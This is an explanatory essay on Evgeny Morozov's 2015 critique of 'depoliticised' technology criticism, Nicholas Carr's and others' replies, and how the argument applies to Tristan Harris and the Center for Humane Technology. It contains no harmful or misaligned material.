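# Evgeny Morozov's "The Taming of Tech Criticism" and the humane-tech movement

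## What does "The Taming of Tech Criticism" argue?

*The Taming of Tech Criticism* is an essay by Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian-born writer on technology and politics, published in the March 2015 issue of the American magazine *The Baffler*. It reviews Nicholas Carr's *The Glass Cage* (2014) and attacks the genre to which the book belongs. That genre, technology criticism, is writing for the general public that judges technologies and the companies that make them, excluding product reviews. Morozov argues that technology criticism without a political project ends up supporting the order it criticises. Other writers later made much the same case against the humane-tech movement, in which mostly former technology employees campaign to stop products from exploiting users' attention and weaknesses. The essay appeared three years before the founding of the movement's main organisation, the Center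 for Humane Technology, and does not mention its co-founder, Tristan Harris.

Morozov came to the subject through politics. In his early twenties he travelled around the former Soviet bloc for a Prague organisation called Transitions, training journalists and bloggers to use new media. The work disillusioned him. He recalled in Columbia Journalism Review's *Evgeny vs. the internet* (2014) that "the governments were far more sophisticated than we thought", hiring their own bloggers and adopting new kinds of surveillance. In his first book, *The Net Delusion* (2011), he attacked the belief that the internet naturally favours democracy.

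His second book, *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), attacked "solutionism", his word for recasting problems of every kind, from political gridlock to weight loss, as things to fix through technological efficiency. Under solutionism, in a line of his from The New Atlantis' *The Imperfectionist*, "politics is out; technocracy is in." Uber, for example, looks like an obvious improvement on a city's taxis if it is considered purely as a digital service, but that view leaves out political questions about regulation, infrastructure and the rights of cab drivers. By 2015 Morozov had come to think the critics of Silicon Valley, himself among them, were leaving out the same questions.

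### Carr's book

Carr, a former executive editor of *Harvard Business Review*, wrote *The Shallows* (2010), about how the internet affects concentration. In *The Glass Cage*, he argues that people lose skill and involvement in the world as software takes over their tasks. Airline pilots now fly by hand for only a few minutes per flight and get worse at it. Inuit hunters who switched to GPS lost older ways of navigating by wind, stars and snowdrifts, and more of them came to harm when the equipment failed.

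Carr's remedy is "human-centred automation", which keeps the person engaged. *What Drives Automation?*, a review by Bulajewski, a working interface designer, gives examples. An autopilot might return control to the pilots at irregular intervals, so that they stay alert and in practice. Medical software might criticise a doctor's diagnosis after it is made, instead of proposing one for the doctor to approve.

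Morozov accepts a fair amount of Carr's argument, including the basic premise that a little automation can free people and too much can dull them. Carr's own page for *The Glass Cage* lists Morozov's neutral summary of the book among the praise. But Morozov doubts that "automation" names one thing. A self-driving car makes the driver unnecessary, face-recognition software extends an ability people already have, and an app that identifies an unknown song does something no listener could do before. His main objection is to the kind of problem Carr thinks he has found.

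### The argument in steps

Morozov does not number his steps, and he returns to some of them several times. In order, they run roughly like this:

1. Critics explain a gadget or app, and people's use of it, by somebody's mistaken ideas about technology.
2. They therefore offer better ideas as the remedy, and address them to consumers and designers.
3. Consumers and designers can change what people buy and what companies sell. Whether a market should supply the thing at all is not up to them, so the market goes unquestioned.
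4. With the market out of the discussion, a social problem turns into a failing of individuals, such as laziness or poor taste in gadgets.
5. Criticism of this kind supports the status quo, whatever the critic intended.

Such criticism is often called "depoliticised" because the critic treats a question of ownership, law or power as one of personal habit, psychology or product design.

Morozov objects to the way critics rely on other people's mistaken ideas as an explanation. A skilled critic can explain nearly anything by supposing that someone is confused about technology, so these explanations take no effort to produce. Morozov grants that people are sometimes confused, but he wants critics to show it case by case.

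Morozov's example, from his own earlier work, is a smart dustbin that photographs its contents and uploads the pictures to Facebook. A critic could interpret the bin as an experiment in getting friends to police one another, or could investigate whether its inventors simply wanted a subsidy from the European Commission. If they did, Heidegger's philosophy would help little in explaining the bin. Morozov does not report investigating this himself, so the example illustrates a rival explanation without establishing that it is correct.

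It is less clear how far the charge extends beyond Carr. Morozov places most popular American critics in a "cultural-romantic or conservative" camp, naming the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the writer Andrew Keen and the psychologist Sherry Turkle. He counts Jonathan Franzen, Dave Eggers, Zadie Smith and Leon Wieseltier as their literary allies. He says they all practise humanist criticism, which judges technology by what it does to human experience, skill and character. In his view, they write as if Mark Zuckerberg might change course after reading Isaiah Berlin. But Carr is the only one of them whose work Morozov examines, and he merely asserts that the others resemble Carr.

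If bad ideas cause the trouble, better ideas are the natural cure, and Morozov admits that he has shouted this slogan himself: "If only consumers and companies knew better!" He then supposes that they did know better. Companies might bring out a few more considerate products, which he compares to fair-trade lattes at Starbucks, an indulgence for the rich and the doubtful. He thinks it more likely that consumers would change their habits. But if the original problem was not technological, he sees no reason to take it to consumers rather than to citizens and institutions.

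### Cars, work and energy meters

Morozov supports his claim that critics leave the market unquestioned mainly with examples, the best of which is the self-driving car. Carr opens his first chapter by remembering a manual Subaru he drove, and worries that people will lose valuable skills once cars drive themselves. Morozov replies that this worry makes sense only if the choice is between an ordinary car and a self-driving one. Countries with excellent public transport do not seem to be full of unhappy, deskilled passengers, he argues, even where the metro trains run themselves, and he adds, "One wonders if Nicholas Carr has heard of Denmark." In Morozov's view, Carr compares the mental effects of two kinds of car and skips the argument about what transport is for and how to pay for it. Carr's criticism becomes, in the essay's best-known phrase, "an elaborate but affirmative footnote to the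 status quo."

The example works because the missing alternative is concrete. It does not carry over to everything in the book, however. Morozov mentions Carr's chapter on pilots only in passing, and there the trick is harder to repeat: whoever owns the airline, somebody has to decide how much of the flying to leave to the autopilot. (Carr's evidence on that point has its own weakness. Mattathias Schwartz, in MIT Technology Review's *Love of Labor* (2014), noted that Airbus planes and the more pilot-oriented Boeings have almost identical safety records.)

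Work is the second example. Carr relies on the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who uses the term "flow" for absorption in a challenging task. In one of his studies, as Sue Halpern recounts in The New York Review of Books, people were happier and more fulfilled at work than in their leisure hours. Carr infers that people misjudge what is good for them, because they long for the working day to end and then waste the evening. He expects that automation that takes their work away will leave them bored and fretful.

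Morozov asks why anyone should accept the present division between work and leisure. With more free time, people might find as much flow in chess or in learning a language. He also recalls that free time used to be political. Trade unions and left-wing parties won the free weekend and limits on working hours, whereas people now look to Google to save them a few minutes by fetching a boarding pass.

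Morozov mostly asserts this. He puts the point about chess as a question and offers no evidence for it, and Csikszentmihalyi's finding counts slightly against him, since it concerns what people did with the leisure they had. But an evening after a tiring job is a poor guide to life with a three-day week, so the finding does not settle the matter for Carr either. Morozov is also not quite fair when he says that Carr has little interest in other ways of organising work. Carr does consider a leisured society in *The Glass Cage*. He finds it implausible because he cannot picture technology magnates agreeing to the redistribution it would require, which is a judgement about power.

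Morozov has better evidence for his claim that Carr turns social problems into personal failings, because he can quote Carr on "our eager but misguided desire for release from what we perceive as toil." Morozov argues instead that people use these technologies out of necessity. They use a microwave because they have no time to cook, and a less intelligent microwave will not help them. He adds that cooking elaborate meals, or looking after one's own children without an app, is much easier for rich people who don't need to work. He gives no figures on time pressure, and says only that it "probably" has something to do with the spread of apps. But his reading of Carr has independent support. Seven months earlier, Schwartz wrote that Carr mostly treats automation as a matter of unenlightened personal choices and endorses resistance by individual consumers, such as a photographer who shoots on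 film.

Morozov spends only a few lines on the smart energy meter, a device that records a household's consumption and reports it to the supplier, but the example is his clearest statement of what he thinks is wrong with humanist criticism. He says humanist critics can explain how to make such a meter more humane, but not whether meters are a sensible response to climate change. He asks, "Why design them humanely if we shouldn't design them at all?" His point is that we should first decide whether to build the meters, and it holds even if they turn out to be a good idea, which he never disputes. He also claims that only critics who can still think in "non-market and non-statist terms" can answer that first question. He gives no reason for this, and it seems wrong, since energy analysts and ministries regularly decide such things in statist terms.

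Morozov concludes that such criticism supports the status quo. His examples show that Carr leaves the status quo alone, but Morozov makes a stronger claim. He calls technology criticism "the theoretical vanguard of the neoliberal project", neoliberalism being the programme of handing as much of life as possible to markets. To do that kind of active harm, criticism would have to divert effort from politics. Morozov does say that humanising Google "distracts us from the more fundamental political tasks at hand", but he gives no example of anyone it distracted. He may be right, but his evidence comes from reading Carr's book, which doesn't show what its readers went on to do.

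### The dilemma for Carr

Morozov's sharpest objection starts from Carr's own acknowledgment that companies follow profit. If Carr means this, his request for more demanding and engaging software is either cynical, because he knows companies will refuse, or naive, because he thinks consumers will give up their love of convenience and make the better design profitable.

Other readers confirm that Carr sees the obstacle. Workers' Liberty's *Another automation possible* (2017), a socialist review of the book, quotes him saying that human-centred design never caught on because the desire for efficiency and profit "trumped" concern for people's minds and bodies. The New Atlantis quotes him saying that businesses "would rarely accept such a trade-off" between productivity and learning. Evan Selinger and Jathan Sadowski, also writing in The New Atlantis, credit him with drawing on political economy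 as well as psychology. Carr warns in the book that people who ignore the commercial and political motives of those who write their software open themselves to manipulation. He also quotes Morozov approvingly on how Google's maps present the city as a shopping mall. Morozov's portrayal of Carr as preoccupied with psychology therefore seems exaggerated. But this evidence also makes the dilemma worse for Carr, because he cannot claim to have overlooked the profit motive.

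Morozov leaves two ways out of this dilemma. The first is that a better design sometimes sells. Bulajewski credits *The Shallows* and similar books with prompting developers to write tools that block social media or silence notifications, and he notes that Apple added a distraction-hiding full-screen mode in 2011. Morozov would presumably put these in the same category as fair-trade lattes. The second is regulation or litigation. A company that cares only about profit will still change a product if a regulator or a court makes the old version expensive, and aviation, Carr's leading case, already has a regulator that warns pilots against relying too much on the autopilot. The dilemma therefore applies to a critic who relies only on persuasion, as Carr does in *The Glass Cage*, but not to one who asks a legislature to require the same redesign.

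### Radical and faux-radical critics

Morozov draws a general distinction between radical and faux-radical critics. Radical critics treat technology companies as economic actors in a historical setting and tie their criticism to a project of social change. Faux-radical critics attack the same companies for their bad ideas and hope that they can become ethical and responsible. Both may sound equally hostile to Silicon Valley, but the radicals see no point in reasoning with a company as if it were taking part in a public debate, while the faux-radicals write essay after essay lamenting how shallow the company is.

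Morozov names Robert McChesney, Dan Schiller and Vincent Mosco as radicals. They are scholars of media and communications who work in Marxist frameworks, and the public hardly notices them. He thinks the last radicals to reach a wide audience were probably Murray Bookchin and Lewis Mumford. Bookchin was fighting for social ecology and Mumford against hierarchical bureaucracy, and neither man's struggle was about technology as such.

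The contrast between radical and faux-radical critics is more a definition than a finding, and it leaves some critics out. A critic who analyses Google as a business and wants stricter law, but doesn't want to replace the market, fits neither category. Carr objected to the sorting itself in *Evgeny Morozov has a litmus test for technology critics*. Morozov still used the same method in "Capitalism's New Clothes" (2019), where he faulted the scholar Shoshana Zuboff for treating capitalism as an aggregate of individual firms. Holmes (2019) quoted that passage with approval.

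By 2015, criticism of technology critics was already a small genre. The Tow Center's *A Handful of Recognized "Critics"* traces it to a 2013 essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell, who argued that these critics compete for attention in the same market as the people they attack. Morozov added a confession that early in his career he fell into the "idealistic trap" of thinking that good ideas would in time crowd out bad ones. He now finds American technology criticism "an empty, vain, and inevitably conservative undertaking" whose practitioners are careerists at best and useful idiots at worst. He says that critics choose philosophy because questions about capital and the state would lose them their popular audience. This is a guess about other people's motives, but his own experience as a critic gives it some value as evidence.

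Morozov is also pessimistic about radical criticism. He argues that it can only be as strong as the political vision behind it, and he sees no such vision in America. Without one, radicals can document the country's decay, for instance by exposing telecom lobbyists, or keep showing that Silicon Valley's promises do not match reality, but both soon bring diminishing returns. As for why anyone should practise technology criticism at all, he writes, "I am afraid I do not have a convincing answer." He advises true radicals to work on more consequential struggles and jot down some thoughts about technology along the way.

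### The missing political programme

John Summers, the editor of *The Baffler*, had described Morozov to Columbia Journalism Review as "a kind of political intellectual without a party". Morozov does have a political programme, but he set it out in a long interview with New Left Review in early 2015 rather than in the essay. He said that five years earlier he had been more or less a social democrat, looking for better ways to regulate Google and Facebook. Now he wanted to know who should own the infrastructure and the data running through it.

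Morozov argues that Google can predict what a person wants more accurately by combining their searches, email and location than by using any one of them alone. Users are therefore better off with a single provider than with two hundred, and he asks whether that provider has to be a private corporation or could be a federation of publicly run services. Since the companies' advantage comes more from data than from algorithms, he proposes taking the data out of the market altogether.

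Morozov saw three possibilities for personal data. Google and Facebook could go on collecting everything. Citizens could own their data and sell them, as Lanier proposed, but Morozov feared this would drive people to obsess about the market value of their own thoughts and emotions. He preferred a third arrangement, in which citizens would own their data but could not sell them, and would share them within a neighbourhood or city for common purposes. Companies would pay a licence fee for access to some attributes of the data, but never all of them. The state would have to pass and enforce the law, but would not have to run the system.

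Morozov again uses public transport as his example, adding detail missing from the passage on self-driving cars. A city that tracked everyone's location could send vehicles where people needed them instead of running trains that are sometimes empty. This would cut costs and help the environment, but it would also require a great deal of monitoring. Morozov said he was "not against monitoring devices as such", though he would not force anyone to wear an electronic bracelet, and he relied on strong legal protection to keep the authorities away from the data. He conceded that too much protection might make the system useless.

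The interview also complicates Morozov's treatment of Lanier. Lanier wants to give people rights in their data that they can sell. This is a proposal about ownership, so he hardly thinks that Silicon Valley merely needs better ideas. His plan still relies on the market, so the charge of leaving the market unquestioned applies to him, but the charge of explaining everything by mistaken beliefs does not fit him well.

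Morozov offered few ideas for how to get there. He was unimpressed by ordinary regulation because, he said, regulating Google in practice meant making it pay more tax. He thought it would take "a very brave" government to declare that private companies should not run these services. He saw no political will for this in Europe, although he wondered what might follow if the left-wing parties Podemos and Syriza won their elections in Spain and Greece. For the time being, he said, people could only describe "some kind of utopian vision" of a society that used technology without neoliberalism.

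## How did Carr and other critics reply?

Morozov argues in the essay that economics explains products better than bad ideas do. He also argues that technology criticism is worthless unless it belongs to a radical project of social change. He could be right about why companies build what they build and still be wrong to dismiss Carr. A doctor can record what coal dust does to miners' lungs without a theory of who should own the mine, and the miners' union would still find the records useful.

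Most replies attacked the charge of worthlessness. Hardly anyone disputed the economic explanation, and the critic who discussed it at greatest length defended it. Morozov seems never to have answered Carr. Bulajewski, the interface designer who had reviewed *The Glass Cage*, wrote in *A Litmus Test for Humanistic Technology Critics* (2015) that he knew of no response by that July. Morozov's best answers therefore have to come from "The Taming of Tech Criticism" itself.

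### Carr's objections

Carr replied on his blog in March 2015. He agreed that popular American writing on technology has little room for radical politics, and said that making more room for it would enrich the debate and might give it greater practical force. But he accused Morozov of setting an ideological "litmus test", under which the only valid criticism is political criticism that shares Morozov's ideology.

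Morozov could answer that he was predicting failure, not deciding who may speak. When he writes that criticism without a radical project "simply doesn't have the goods", he is describing what it can achieve, and he includes his own career in that judgment. His test is also broader than Carr suggests, since he admires Bookchin and Mumford, who fought for different things. But Carr has the stronger argument, because Morozov measures success by one side's politics. Morozov says that even if Carr got everything he asked for, it would not be "a victory for progressive politics", and he never explains why a conservative should care.

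Carr also complains that Morozov, who is quick to spot vague words in other people's writing, doesn't define his own key terms, including radicalism, social transformation and an "emancipatory political vision". Carr is partly right. Morozov says what makes a critic's explanations radical, but not what the radical project is for or how anyone would recognise one. Readers had to find the New Left Review interview for that. His charge of worthlessness therefore depends on an undefined term, although his economic explanation has a usable definition behind it.

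Carr belongs to a tradition of criticism that begins with how tools shape what people perceive, think and do. His most serious objection is that Morozov wrongly assumes critics take away from politics whatever attention they give to personal experience. Morozov offers no evidence for such a strict trade-off.

Morozov's argument is stronger when it is about the questions critics ask rather than how they divide their time. In *The Glass Cage*, Carr notes that automated trading is eroding the skills of financial professionals. Morozov asks, "How is this not good news?" Carr had considered how algorithms affect traders, but not how traders and algorithms affect everyone else. Starting from the user's experience led him away from the public question in this case, but it doesn't always. He found the problem of pilots' fading skills the same way, and that problem matters to everyone on the plane.

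### Flourishing and resistance

Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who had reviewed *The Glass Cage* very favourably, replied in a blog post at The New Atlantis. He asks why a book about automation has to serve progressive politics, and suggests that by the same standard anyone writing about Bach would have to denounce the music industry. Morozov had already addressed this objection, granting that a narrow focus would be fine if critics only judged whether a gadget was well made or beautiful. But Carr diagnoses a social problem and proposes a remedy, so it is fair to ask whether the remedy would work.

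Jacobs's political defence of Carr is harder to dismiss. Carr weighs gains in efficiency and safety against harm to human flourishing, which Jacobs says is "what politics is all about." Jacobs adds that people who cannot function without automation will hardly be able to resist the political and economic order. Carr could be helping to prepare for such resistance by getting readers to think about a more active life.

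Jacobs's argument about resistance is weak as it stands. He gives no example, and it isn't obvious that someone who gets lost without GPS makes a worse trade unionist. Morozov could point out that workers won the free weekend through unions and parties, regardless of how well they could navigate. But Jacobs is right about flourishing, and Morozov's own argument depends on the same point. When Morozov suggests that people with more free time might become absorbed in chess or a foreign language, he is judging what makes a life go well. Without such a judgement, he could not say why shorter working hours are worth a political fight. Humanist criticism can at least help radicals decide which goals to pursue.

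Jacobs later became much gloomier about what such criticism achieves. In *From Tech Critique to Ways of Living*, another New Atlantis essay, he calls the argument shared by earlier critics such as Ivan Illich, Ursula Franklin and Neil Postman "cogent and correct" but says it has done nothing to slow the technologies they opposed. They made it mainly in books, which few people read, and most people choose whatever saves mental effort without cutting them off from their peers. Jacobs turns instead to Daoism, and to a village in the *Tao Te Ching* where people have powerful tools but leave them unused.

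This comes close to Morozov's own admission of defeat, and it comes from someone who thinks the humanists are right. But it doesn't show that a radical project would have done better. By Morozov's account, the Marxist critics of technology have hardly any public.

### Partial improvements

L. M. Sacasas published the most accommodating reply, *Tech Criticism! What is it Good For?*, on his blog The Frailest Thing in July 2015. He agrees with Morozov that people who criticise technology must do it for the sake of something else, but he thinks their purposes can vary. A libertarian, a Marxist and a Roman Catholic will each have their own reasons, and he would like their work to mix.

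He then gives two arguments against what he calls "revolution or bust". The first is that marginal improvements for some people are better than none. The second is that a democratic political response to technology has to come from deliberation and consent, so anything that helps the public understand the stakes can be valuable, even if the analysis is partial.

Sacasas anticipates Morozov's answer that people may understand the stakes but lack the means to act. As an example of silence becoming a luxury good, he cites the philosopher Matthew Crawford's description of the business-class lounge at Charles de Gaulle airport. Crawford saw no advertisements there and heard only the occasional spoon against china, while other passengers sat outside in the usual din. Sacasas concedes that technology criticism may likewise turn into "therapy or life-coaching for the wealthy." Morozov had drawn a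 similar implication from Carr's book, that the rich would cultivate their skills while the poor made do with virtual substitutes.

The lounge example partly supports Morozov, because a traveller who reads Crawford and learns to value silence still can't afford the ticket. But one obvious remedy is to restrict advertising and noise in the rest of the airport, and that requires persuading voters or officials that silence matters. Crawford was arguing for an "attentional commons", so his observation about experience came with a political demand. The demand is modest, since an airport can take down its advertisements without anyone replacing the market. Of all the examples in these replies, this one is the strongest evidence against the charge of worthlessness.

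### Do bad ideas explain the products?

Sacasas was less careful in a follow-up post, *Humanist Technology Criticism*. He says humanist critics should prefer technologies that operate at a humane scale, serve humane ends, leave people room to develop their capabilities, keep moral responsibility clear, and accept some human limits. He argues that such criticism is needed because a "not insubstantial element" in the culture that drives technology feels disgust at the human condition, and especially at the body. This explanation blames bad ideas, and Morozov wanted critics to prove such explanations case by case. Sacasas offers no evidence that this disgust has shaped any product.

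Bulajewski attacked the passage on his blog, Mr. Teacup. He wrote that in more than ten years in the technology industry, some of them in Silicon Valley, he had never met a Singularitarian, someone who looks forward to machines surpassing human intelligence. The programmers he knew, left to themselves, gave users too many features and too much control, because they designed for people like themselves. He thinks companies automate simply to cut labour costs.

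He adds that "human" is too loose a standard to explain much. A common complaint is that people lose part of their humanity when they have to learn and serve a machine. Carr complains of nearly the opposite, that they lose it when automation shuts them out.

Bulajewski offers the best support for the economic explanation in the exchange, but he relies on one designer's experience, and part of that experience counts against it. He attributes networked light bulbs and fridges that display Twitter to programmers' delight in showing what they can make a device do, which is an attitude rather than a profit motive. Morozov's economic question, why startups with ridiculous ideas attract venture capital so easily, applies even to these products. An answer would explain how the light bulb got its funding, but not why anyone wanted to build it. The economic explanation works better for workplace automation,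 because employers want to spend less on wages.

Bulajewski also tries to defend Morozov over the litmus test, though he agrees that it is indefensible as Carr stated it. He argues that critics don't have to be radicals to say anything true, but that those who expose something fundamental about technology are already engaged in a radical project, whether they know it or not, because economic and political questions lie underneath. So he thinks honest critics will probably end up further left than they began. His examples are Morozov, who once held mainstream liberal views, and Carr and Andrew Keen, who both seemed to him to have moved left.

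Three careers are weak evidence, especially since Bulajewski judges Keen's by how he came across in a debate. If any real insight counts as radical whatever its author believes, no critic could be a counterexample. Counting insights this way also means dropping the charge of worthlessness, because anything Carr got right about pilots would then belong to the radical project.

Bulajewski also argues, more practically, that technologists ignore humanist books, while political critics have an audience and a means of acting. But *The Shallows* had some effect on developers by his own earlier account, and Morozov saw no movement in America for radical critics to join.

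### Users and alternatives

Sara Watson's *Toward a Constructive Technology Criticism* (2016), a report for the Tow Center at Columbia University, draws on 25 interviews with journalists and critics. Morozov declined or ignored her interview requests. She faults him for taking ideas apart without offering alternatives and for ignoring the people who use the technologies. Both charges concern his work in general, and she bases them largely on reviews of *To Save Everything, Click Here* and on a magazine profile. The charge about users comes from the journalist Alexis Madrigal, who objected that Morozov described the ideology of people who track their own health and habits without adequately explaining how they use the devices.

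By 2015 Morozov accepted this standard. In the essay he complains that critics treat users and manufacturers as "imaginary, theoretical constructs" instead of studying them ethnographically, by observing them and talking to them. But he reports no such study of his own, even for his suggestion that people turn to apps because they lack time. Madrigal's objection therefore applies to the essay too, including its economic explanation. Lack of time may well explain the apps better than laziness does, but showing this would take research.

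Watson calls the essay a "defeatist salvo" and says Morozov never answers his own question about what technology criticism can accomplish, which he admits. She wants critics to propose alternatives and give readers practical ways of living with technology. Morozov would probably see this as more advice for consumers. Her complaint about his lack of alternatives was out of date when she made it, since he had set out his plan for personal data a year earlier. It fits the essay better, where the main alternative is good public transport. She does agree with him about the best-known critics, writing that arguments like Carr's and Sherry Turkle's end up favouring the status quo.

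### Carr turns to regulation

Carr's *How to Fix Social Media*, published in The New Atlantis in 2021, proposes a Digital Communications Act with two parts. Companies that carry personal messages would have to transmit them without discrimination, and could not exploit the contents or related personal data commercially. Anything broadcast to the public would have to meet a "public interest" standard like the one Congress imposed on radio stations in 1927, and the Federal Communications Commission would oversee this. Follower counts would help to separate the two categories. Carr treats someone with a hundred followers as having a conversation, and someone with a hundred thousand as a broadcaster. He calls the problem "a societal challenge, not a technological one", a view close to Morozov's.

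One respondent objected that people say they value privacy but hand over their data anyway. Carr answered in *Don't Wait for Silver Bullets for Social Media Reform* that they had no choice, because the companies in effect required people to give up personal data to have a social life. This answer considered necessity, which Morozov had accused Carr in 2015 of neglecting when he blamed confusion and laziness. Carr's proposal also drew a response from at least one legislator, Senator Josh Hawley, who backed the privacy rules but rejected the public-interest standard in *A response to "How to Fix Social Media" by Nicholas Carr*.

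This weakens the claim that humanist critics cannot engage with politics. Morozov could reply that Carr still leaves communication to private companies and even hopes that privacy rules will encourage competition among them. But a ban on making money from people's messages would hurt the companies far more than a few considerate products would. Carr addressed law and institutions without a radical project, but he did so in a history of communications law, with little about the experience of using social media. His article therefore shows that a humanist critic can engage with politics, but it is weaker evidence that humanist criticism leads critics to do so.

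Four years later, Carr had largely given up on the idea. In *Who can save us from social media?*, an extract from his book *Superbloom*, Carr (2025) writes that it is "too late to rethink the system" but maybe not too late "to change ourselves." He has some sympathy for "frictional design", meaning laws that would slow platforms down, for instance by delaying each post a few minutes or charging a small fee to reach more than 1,000 people, but he expects users to find the delays intolerable. The Hedgehog Review's *Taking Tech to Task* recounts reading on in the hope of a remedy and finding that Carr judged frictional design too little, too late.

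Carr has partly moved towards Morozov's economic explanation. In 2026 he told Pullen, in *The algorithm isn't going to serve you this Nicholas Carr interview*, that feeds work against long articles because the companies "make their money by us changing our focus". In *Superbloom*, however, he says that technological progress continues whatever the companies do.

Carr again looks to individuals and their habits for a remedy, as Morozov found he did in 2015, although this time he considered the law first. His main evidence that the law fails comes from Europe, where people can opt out of data collection, targeted advertising and, since 2023, personalised feeds. Carr says these rights have not changed how most users behave. But an opt-out leaves the company's preferred setting in place for everyone who does nothing. In 2021 Carr himself had cited the results of an opt-in system. When Apple began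 asking iPhone owners whether apps could track them, six per cent agreed.

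## Does the argument fit Tristan Harris and the Center for Humane Technology?

Morozov's argument fits the Center's early work better than Harris's later lobbying. Unlike Carr, who often blamed bad products on confused ideas, Harris blamed the attention economy, the business of winning people's attention and selling it to advertisers. But until about 2019 he proposed his remedies mostly to designers and executives who earned their living from that business. Morozov's objections to persuasion became much weaker once Harris turned to legislators.

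In *First Silicon Valley Sold You Social Media*, Tveten compared the humane-tech movement with the one Morozov had attacked in a 2014 article on "digital detox". Sacasas, the blogger who had defended humanist criticism in 2015, noticed that a prominent attack on the Center repeated the argument of "The Taming of Tech Criticism".

### Detox and slot machines

Morozov came closest to Harris's subject in *The Mindfulness Racket*, a 2014 article in The New Republic. Executives and celebrities were urging people to unplug for an hour or a week. Arianna Huffington's company had launched a stress-tracking app called "GPS for the Soul", and Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, had promised to keep gadgets away from his meals. Morozov expected people to return from such breaks refreshed and use the same products as before. He complained that the campaigners had no "robust political plan", and that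 talk of "detox" put all the blame on consumers.

Morozov himself blamed the products for addiction to social media. Twitter tempts its users to keep checking how many people have responded to each tweet, because more clicking produces more data for advertisers. He wanted critics to examine such features the way Natasha Dow Schüll examined Las Vegas gambling machines in *Addiction by Design*. Casino operators blame addiction on the gambler's morals or biology, but Schüll blamed machines that the industry designs to feed it. Morozov wrote that with social media too, "our addiction is manufactured, not natural."

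Harris himself argues something very close to this. In 2019 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that pulling down a feed to refresh it works like a slot machine, and that users who try to control themselves have "a thousand engineers" working against them.

In 2014 Morozov also hoped that unplugging might grow into social movements that would make time and attention political issues and develop "alternative practices, institutions, and designs". So he thought better design was worth having if a movement demanded it. A year later he compared considerate products to fair-trade lattes. Harris does better by the 2014 standard, but it still requires a political plan and a movement behind it.

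### Time Well Spent

Harris studied at Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab and joined Google when it bought his company in 2011. There he wrote a slide deck called "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", which spread through the company and led Google to make him its "design ethicist". According to the podcast The Gray Area, he soon found that he could not change enough from the inside, because the business depended on taking more and more of people's time.

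Harris left in 2016 to work full-time on Time Well Spent, a non-profit campaign. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How do you ethically steer the thoughts and actions* describes the campaign's aim as rapid, coordinated change among technology companies. The campaign used public advocacy, ethical design standards, design education and policy recommendations. The Atlantic's profile of Harris, which appears in getAbstract's *The Binge Breaker*, describes the aim as persuading the tech world to help people "disengage more easily from its devices".

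Two of Morozov's charges do not fit Harris. Harris said that companies were in a "race to the bottom of the brain stem" because the market rewards whoever holds people's attention longest, so he did not blame the products on mistaken ideas. He also refused to blame users for weak willpower. But he did ask designers for the remedy, so he faced the dilemma that Morozov had set for Carr: a company that profits from attention has little reason to help people look away.

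Coordinated change was a partial answer, since a company that reforms alone may lose users to its rivals. But Time Well Spent had no way to make companies coordinate. Harris's years at Google are good evidence for Morozov on this point. Harris told the senators that he had failed there because "companies don't have the right incentive to change".

### The Center's first year

Harris and other former technology employees founded the Center for Humane Technology in early 2018. Sacasas's *The Tech Backlash We Really Need*, in The New Atlantis, listed its four lines of work: inspiring humane design, applying political pressure, creating a "cultural awakening" and engaging technology workers. Even the political work was aimed at design, since the Center planned, according to Tveten, to lobby Congress to press hardware makers such as Apple and Samsung to change their design standards.

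Maya Indira Ganesh, a researcher and activist writing on The Society Pages, noticed that the phrases "big data" and "your personal data" appeared nowhere on the Center's website. She asked how the Center could stop the harm without challenging how companies make money from attention. She thought it disingenuous that people who had grown rich in the industry did not confront this. She also objected to the word "addiction", which she thought made the problem one of individual attention and "individual salvation". That objection is weaker, because Schüll and Morozov had used the same word to blame the manufacturer.

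Tveten pointed to a conflict of interest. The companies that the Center promoted as examples of humane design included Asana, a maker of productivity software whose co-founder, Justin Rosenstein, sat on the Center's advisory board. The Center's fiscal sponsor, a non-profit called Reboot, hosted the National Day of Unplugging, the kind of event Morozov had mocked in 2014.

Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel made the fullest case against the Center in a Guardian essay, "Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself" (2018). They called its outlook "tech humanism" and argued that this outlook depoliticised the issue. They said that by focusing on how people use their devices and how engineers design them, the Center ignored the fact that "a few billionaires" own and control the infrastructure. They expected companies to make superficial changes that would calm public anger and leave Silicon Valley more powerful.

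In The Frailest Thing's *Cyborg Discourse is Useless*, Sacasas wrote that this part of Tarnoff and Weigel's essay "reiterates Morozov's 2015 critique", and he thought they were almost certainly right. The critique fairly describes the Center's plans in early 2018. Harris did talk about power, but he meant the advantage a magician gains over an audience by knowing the weaknesses of other people's minds, whereas Tarnoff and Weigel meant ownership.

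### Facebook and "time well spent"

Their main example was Facebook, which had just begun to use Harris's slogan. Announcing the company's results in January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook had shown fewer viral videos "to make sure people's time is well spent". According to Facebook (2018), this and other changes reduced use by roughly 50 million hours a day. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) reported that this was a fall of about 5 per cent. The reduction was about two minutes a day for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users.

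Tarnoff and Weigel argued that Facebook could easily absorb the loss of user hours, because the time that remained could yield more valuable data. A person who argues with a cousin in the comments reveals more than one who silently watches a viral video.

Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, similarly told investors that getting people to engage with more of their friends' posts had increased the opportunities to make money, Business Recorder reported. The analyst Michael Pachter, quoted in Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*, inferred "better quality engagement and better ability to target ads."

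Neither put a value on the data. Facebook's revenue for the quarter was 47 per cent higher than a year earlier, but revenue for the whole of 2017 also rose by 47 per cent, so the quarter's growth is little evidence of the change's effect. The accounts show no harm to the business from the change, which is enough to support Tarnoff and Weigel's claim that Facebook could adopt the slogan without giving up anything important.

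They had less evidence that tech humanism "could even help the industry evade meaningful reform". Zuckerberg's slogan did not spare him from having to appear before Congress that April. But companies do cite humane design changes in their defence. At the June 2019 Senate hearing where Harris testified, Maggie Stanphill, a director of user experience at Google, outlined the company's efforts to improve its users' "digital wellbeing" (*Testimony of Maggie Stanphill*, 2019). Her testimony shows how a company might use humane design to argue against regulation, but not that the argument persuaded the senators.

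### What screen-time tools achieve

By then, Apple and Google had also taken up some of Harris's ideas. Voices of VR's *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris* credits him with wild success in getting screen-time tracking features into both companies' operating systems.

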